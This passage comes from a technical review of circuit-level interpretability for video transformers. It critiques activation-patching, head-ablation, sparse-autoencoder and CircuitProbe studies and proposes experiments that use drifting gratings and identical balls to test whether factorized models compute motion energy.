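A stricter test of TCOW could use a video in which two identical balls fall into identical cups, which then cross. Researchers would run the video twice, marking a different ball each time. They would copy the activity of both cups' patch tokens from one run into the other, at a point just before the cups cross, and block later frames from using the original mark. If TCOW keeps a record for each object, its target mask should follow the other cup to the end of the video. TCOW would probably need training on identical cups first, since a network that cannot follow them has no such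 record to copy.

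## Extending circuit-level analysis to temporal reasoning

Copying activity between runs can show where a network keeps a record. A circuit study also aims to identify which attention heads and MLPs compute the record and how they pass it on. Most such studies have examined language models. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) is one of the closest attempts for a video transformer. It analyses how a ViViT model represents a strike and a miss in bowling.

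### A strike and a gutter ball

Chereddy used a released version of ViViT with joint attention, so any conclusion about factorized models is an inference from these results. The model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and divides each clip into 3,136 two-frame tubelets. Chereddy compared two ten-second bowling clips, one in which the ball hits the pins and one in which it rolls into the gutter. ViViT correctly labels both clips "bowling", which doesn't require it to distinguish the outcomes.

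A linear probe on the classification token separated the two clips with 100% accuracy from layer 0 onwards. Chereddy rejected this result because the probe was probably detecting superficial differences between the recordings. A linear probe on the token's 768 numbers can separate almost any 769 examples, whatever their labels, so perfect accuracy on samples from two recordings means very little.

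The next step was to subtract the activity for the gutter clip from the activity for the strike clip at each layer:

Δ = a(strike) − a(gutter)

The average length of this difference, Δ, rose from about 75 at layer 5 to more than 250 at the last layer. Chereddy interprets the rise as the network gradually amplifying the outcome signal. But Δ includes everything that differs between the clips, such as the lighting and the background. It could also grow because each layer adds to the residual stream, which can make all activity larger. Dividing Δ by the typical size of the activity at each layer would test for this general growth.

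Chereddy then copied the output of one attention or MLP block at a time from the strike run into the gutter run. The measure of success compares the change this causes at layer 11, Δ(patch), with the original difference there:

recovery = sign(Δ(patch) · Δ) × |Δ(patch)| / |Δ|

| Layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 50.2% | 57.5% |
| 6 | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| 7 | 40.4% | 42.6% |
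| 8 | 37.7% | 42.1% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 43.4% |

Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and the MLPs combine it into a concept. The MLP figure is higher than the attention figure in six of the seven layers, but the average difference is only 5 percentage points. The 14 values also add up to about 670%, so they are not shares of a whole.

A more serious weakness is that the formula compares the lengths of the two changes and uses their directions only to choose a plus or minus sign. If a patch changed the activity by 60% of the original length, but at an angle of 89 degrees to Δ, the formula would give a recovery of 60%, even though the change along Δ would be only about 1%. Patching from an unrelated video could therefore produce a high score, and Chereddy does not report this control.

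In a separate test, Chereddy set to zero the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the label "bowling". The score for that label fell only from 17.0 to 16.7 in the strike clip and hardly changed in the gutter clip. This fits the earlier finding that scenery is often enough to label a Kinetics clip. Chereddy infers that the network computes the outcome separately from the label, but the test measured only the label's score.

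One pair of clips can show that ViViT's activity differs between two videos that it labels the same but, as Chereddy acknowledges, can't show that the difference represents success. Falling pins also produce more movement than standing ones. And because a single late frame can show whether the pins fell, a network could represent the outcome without comparing frames.

### Redundant heads

*Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) tested outcomes on many more videos. One task used 1,000 clips from Something-Something V2 in which an action, such as picking something up, either succeeds or fails. Another used 1,000 clips of people pushing or pulling objects left or right. The paper studied four encoders with joint attention, each with 384 heads.

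They ranked the heads the way VTCD ranks concepts. In each of 3,000 trials, they removed a random quarter of the heads, trained a new linear classifier on the encoder's averaged tokens, and measured the loss of accuracy on a ten-action task. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output over many clips.

The table shows how removing the most or least important quarter of the heads changed accuracy, in points.

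| Encoder | Direction, most important | Direction, least important | Outcome, most important | Outcome, least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | −31.1 | +1.8 | −19.3 | +2.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −20.7 | +3.2 | −16.1 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE | −10.0 | +2.5 | −11.8 | +2.1 |
| VideoMAE V2 | −8.9 | +8.9 | −6.1 | +3.2 |

In V-JEPA, removing about half of the heads only slightly reduced performance on any task, as long as the least important were removed first. However, the heads were ranked by their importance to the action task, so the ranking could underrate a head that matters only for direction.

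Heads that attend to nearby tokens were especially important as a group. Removing the quarter of V-JEPA's heads with the shortest spatial reach lowered accuracy on the action task by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 points for the quarter ranked most important. Yang and colleagues also changed one central token slightly and measured how far the effect spread. In the final layers, the half of the heads with the shortest reach spread it to distant tokens more strongly than the half with the longest reach. A joint model can therefore also rely on chains of short steps, so the two-step route in a factorized model seems less unusual.

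Another experiment is relevant to the choice between motion energy and matching. Yang and colleagues replaced the attention weights of some heads with fixed weights that depended only on the distance between tokens in space and time, so these heads' attention no longer varied with the content of the video. For the quarter of the heads with the shortest reach in time, the fixed weights restored 75% of the accuracy lost by removing those heads.

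Motion energy needs only fixed delays, whereas matching has to find a different location for each video. The result suggests that much of what these heads do could be fixed filtering. However, the test used action labels, and fixed weights could also help predict those by averaging the appearance of neighbouring frames. Repeating the test on the left-or-right task with moving dots would be more informative.

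### What else makes video harder than text

Researchers have much more activity to search in video models. For one 64-frame clip, each layer of the large V-JEPA 2 model produces 8.4 million numbers. Storing one layer's activity for 10,000 of these clips at 32-bit precision would take about 336 gigabytes. Even in the smaller ViViT model, patching each token's activation separately at every layer would take more than 37,000 runs per pair of clips.

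Clean pairs of inputs are also harder to make for video than for text. In a sentence, a researcher can replace one name with another and leave every other word in place. Making a ball roll left instead of right in a video changes when it appears in most of the patches it crosses. Copying a token between the model's runs on the two videos then changes both what is at a location and when it is there.

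Finally, a model may represent a quantity across many dimensions. Steering the motion direction decoded from V-JEPA 2 required using many probes at once, so a circuit for direction may not pass through a few heads or units that a researcher can easily isolate.

### Prisma and sparse autoencoders

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is a software toolkit for circuit-level analysis of image and video transformers. It lets researchers record and change activity inside more than 75 models, and includes tools for finding circuits. The paper lists two video encoders, ViViT and V-JEPA. A study of TimeSformer would probably need additional code to access the temporal and spatial steps separately.

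Prisma also supports sparse autoencoders. A network may represent more properties than it has units, so a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting each token as a longer list of features, of which only a few are active. One common version works as follows:

z = TopK(ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c))

x′ = W₂z + b

Here x is the original token, z holds the features and x′ is the reconstruction. W₁, W₂, b and c are learned. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training makes x′ as close to x as possible. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* used 16,384 features for V-JEPA 2, with at most 32 active for each token.

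Joseph and colleagues report releasing trained autoencoders for CLIP and DINO. Both are image models, so the autoencoders can't contain features for motion. Image features were also much less sparse than those of language models. CLIP had more than 500 active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2, an early language model.

Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to VideoMAE, which has joint attention, and to the image encoder DINOv2. In DINOv2, features often flickered. For example, a feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, vanish in frame 4 and return in frame 6. The correlation between a feature's activity in neighbouring frames was 0.277, compared with 0.435 for the model's original activations. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute this to TopK,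 which keeps only the 64 most active features for each token, so a small change in the token can alter which features are kept.

Rewarding the autoencoder for using similar features at the same location in successive frames reduced the flicker. Combined with grouping the features, this raised the correlation to as much as 0.462, although the reconstruction became less accurate. The fix made little difference to VideoMAE, which had already learned from video.

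Such smoothing could hide motion energy. As a grating drifts, the outputs of the two filters in a quadrature pair should rise and fall, and training that rewards steady features would discourage an autoencoder from representing them. Sparse features also can't be negative, so a filter whose output swings between positive and negative would need two features, and a quadrature pair would need four, each active during a different part of the cycle. Researchers looking for motion energy should therefore start with an autoencoder trained without smoothing and expect groups of four features.

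Dokme and Vishwanath also tested which features mattered for recognising actions. In one smoothed autoencoder for DINOv2, they set to zero the ten features that a probe weighted most heavily, and the probe's accuracy fell from 20.2% to 10.9%. Removing ten random features had almost no effect. This shows which features the probe relied on, but not whether DINOv2 itself uses them.

### CircuitProbe and video-language models

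*CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) begins its circuit analysis after a vision encoder has turned the video into tokens for a language model. The language model attends to tokens from all frames, which is closer to joint than to factorized attention.

The researchers first tested where information about objects enters the language model. They replaced visual tokens with an average visual token and asked questions that the model had previously answered correctly. For one version of LLaVA-NeXT, replacing an average of 354 tokens on the relevant object lowered accuracy on open questions from 100% to 17.3%, while replacing 900 random tokens lowered it only to 89.3%. Replacing the object's visual tokens with its written name brought accuracy back to 82.9%. Much of the task therefore depended on the object's identity, which a word can convey without any information about motion.

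Zhang and colleagues also rearranged the frames. Reversing them reduced the accuracy of one LLaVA-OneVision model to 54.4%, while shuffling them reduced it to 79.3%. They suggest that the models accumulate evidence from separate frames and give more weight to recent ones. The larger effect of reversal is partly ambiguous, since reversing a video can change the correct answer to a question about what happened first.

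Finally, they looked for "temporal heads", which attend strongly to the video and spread that attention over several frames. To measure the spread, they used

n = 1 / Σ p(t)²

where p(t) is the share of the head's video attention that goes to frame t. A head that attends equally to four frames scores 4, and one that attends to a single frame scores 1.

This definition would be misleading in a search for motion detectors. A head that averages all the frames gets the highest possible score, although an average contains no information about their order. A motion energy circuit needs a head that reads only the previous frame, but that head would score 1 and fail the test.

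Zhang and colleagues strengthened the output of the temporal heads in different groups of layers. In the best case, accuracy on a benchmark of temporal questions rose from 73.6% to 76.0%. In the other 35 combinations of model, clip length and layers that they report, accuracy changed by no more than 1 point and sometimes fell. This is weak evidence that the heads they found are responsible for temporal reasoning.

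### A proposed test programme for a factorized model

Existing tools could test motion processing in a factorized model much more directly. The predictions in the programme proposed below follow from the models of vision described earlier.

The comparison would use a factorized network and a joint network that differ only in attention. Both should have two attention steps per layer, whereas in TimeSformer the divided version has two and the joint version has one. In the factorized network, each token would attend only to the same location in other frames in the first step, and only to its own frame in the second. In the joint network, each token would attend to every token in both steps. The two networks could then have the same number of parameters and the same starting weights, and be trained on the same videos.

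Both networks should receive consecutive frames and use single-frame patches, so that tubelets can't detect motion before attention begins. Researchers should train several copies of each network, some on ordinary video and the others on a mixture of ordinary and motion-only video. If only the copies trained on the mixture detected the motion of dots, the cause would be the training data and not the attention pattern.

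Researchers should also run every test on untrained copies of the model. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A supposed motion circuit that also appears in an untrained copy would be an artefact of the method or the architecture.

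**Pairs of clips made from the same frames.** A grating whose stripes repeat every 32 pixels and move 8 pixels per frame returns to its starting position after four frames. An eight-frame clip of it drifting right contains exactly the same pictures as a clip of it drifting left:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase, drifting right | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
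| Phase, drifting left | 0° | 270° | 180° | 90° | 0° | 270° | 180° | 90° |

The two clips differ only in the order of frames 2, 4, 6 and 8, so they form a clean pair, like the sentence pairs that language researchers make by replacing a word. The starting phase should vary between pairs so that a network can't learn to tell the direction from frame 2 alone.

The next table compares the outputs expected from a network that uses motion energy and from one that obtains optical flow by matching points, for stimuli where the two should differ.

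| Stimulus | Motion energy | Matching points |
|---|---|---|
| Square wave without its fundamental, stepping right by a quarter cycle | Leftward motion | Rightward motion |
| Random dots stepping right and reversing contrast on every frame | Leftward motion | No consistent direction |
| Plaid | Early units follow the gratings, later ones the whole pattern | Matches at the crossings follow the whole pattern |
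| Two dot patterns sliding through each other | Both directions at the same place | One displacement at each point |
| Distinctive object jumping 64 pixels | No reliable direction | Correct direction |

In the factorized network, tokens from frame 3 are identical in the leftward and rightward clips until the first temporal step, so any difference that appears at that step must come from the temporal heads. Patching in the outputs of all 12 heads from the leftward clip would turn these tokens into their leftward versions. A more useful test is to find the fewest heads that need to be patched to reverse the direction decoded by a readout.

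Suppose one head carries the even and odd responses from the previous frame, cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the grating's phase. The opponent energy for rightward motion is 4. In frame 3, replacing this head's output with its output from the leftward run reverses the sign of both responses, and the opponent energy becomes −4. In frame 4, the same replacement should have no effect, because the previous frame, frame 3, is the same in both clips.

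Replacing only the even response gives a more specific prediction. The opponent energy becomes

4 · (sin²θ − cos²θ) = −4 · cos 2θ

Its average over all starting positions is zero, but its value for individual clips should vary between −4 and 4 along this curve. There is no obvious reason why a network that locates the stripes in both frames and subtracts their positions would follow the same curve. If the curve fits the trained networks well but not the untrained ones, that would be strong evidence that the trained networks compute motion energy.

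The network might compute the direction of motion after the first layer. In later layers, the classification token can also carry information between frames, and researchers would have to block this route before concluding that a temporal head was responsible. Heads that read the next frame could duplicate those that read the previous one, so researchers should patch groups of heads as well as single ones.

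Researchers could block the joint network's direct attention links between different locations in different frames, which the factorized network lacks. If the joint network then failed on large jumps but not on gratings, it would probably be using those links for matching rather than for local motion energy.

The last test concerns object identity. Two identical balls start side by side, with one marked only in the first frame. In half of the clips they pass around each other and change places, and in the other half they approach and turn back. The final frames are the same in both cases, so only the balls' history determines where the marked one is.

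Motion energy alone isn't enough for this task, but matching is if each step is short. If the network keeps an object file for each ball, swapping the two files halfway through, as in the test suggested for TCOW, should make it choose the other ball.

With 200 pairs of clips, a network that guesses between two answers would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. This is precise enough to detect the reversals that the theories predict, but detecting small differences between the two networks would require more clips and more trained copies.

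### How far automation could carry the search

A complete circuit search would be too large to do by hand. A Base-size factorized model has 300 components, counting each temporal head, spatial head and MLP as one, and about 43,000 possible connections from earlier components to later ones. A joint model with one attention step per layer has about 11,000 possible connections. Patching each connection in the factorized model once for each of 100 pairs of clips would take 4.3 million runs.

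Automatic methods make this more practical. One uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. Another repeatedly removes connections that barely affect the result, and Prisma already works with a program that does this. But if two heads do the same job, the program can remove either one with little effect and must then keep the other, so the circuit it reports may depend on the order of removal.

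Researchers developed these methods mainly on language models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) calls applying them to vision non-trivial because the inputs are so different, and investigates whether similar searches can find reliable circuits in image transformers. Video adds the problem that the relevant tokens change from frame to frame.

AI agents could also generate and test explanations of individual units. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used agents to describe MLP neurons, then tested how well the descriptions predicted when the neurons would be active. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he describes as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues from work on image and language models that most neurons are understandable without a sparse autoencoder. Both works come from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

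Motion would be a good test of this approach because the squaring step of motion energy should happen in MLP neurons. An agent might propose that a neuron prefers rightward motion at 4 pixels per frame. A program could then generate new gratings, plaids and dots to test this immediately, so nobody would have to judge whether the description sounds right.

Tools that translate activity directly into text are less suitable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe its activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. TimeSformer can't write text, so it would first need a connection to a language model. Even then, a description such as "something is moving right" would not distinguish motion energy from matching.

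### Whether a complete explanation is worth pursuing

Some leading research groups have become less interested in explaining whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, but now concentrates more on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

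Lindsey's reasons concern the urgent needs of safety work on language models, and they don't imply that a small circuit in a video encoder can't be found. Testing for motion energy requires explaining only one computation, rather than everything TimeSformer has learned, and equations predict what each stage of that computation should do. The practical benefit of finding such a circuit is uncertain, though, since a behavioural test may be enough to show whether a model detects motion reliably.

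A similar disagreement arose in 2024 over extending circuit research from language to images. One side argued that researchers should first show the methods are useful somewhere, because the main obstacles are probably the same in every kind of network. The other side pointed out that image models are often much smaller than language models of comparable ability, and that it is easier to construct inputs for them with a known ideal output.

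Motion strengthens the second argument because the correct velocity of a synthetic grating is known exactly, and vision science supplies competing predictions for the same clip. Few language tasks offer both. Joseph and colleagues add that vision needs its own tools, because image patches have no fixed vocabulary and vision model outputs often need different decoding methods. The basic interventions still transfer, since patching a head works the same way whether its tokens come from a sentence or a video.

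Those who favoured studying images also thought that people have fewer ready-made concepts for what image models compute, so researchers would have to learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. A search for motion mechanisms that tests only for quadrature pairs, matches and object files could therefore miss a method that vision scientists have never described. Researchers could reduce this risk by finding the heads whose removal changes the reported direction before comparing their activity with the known models.
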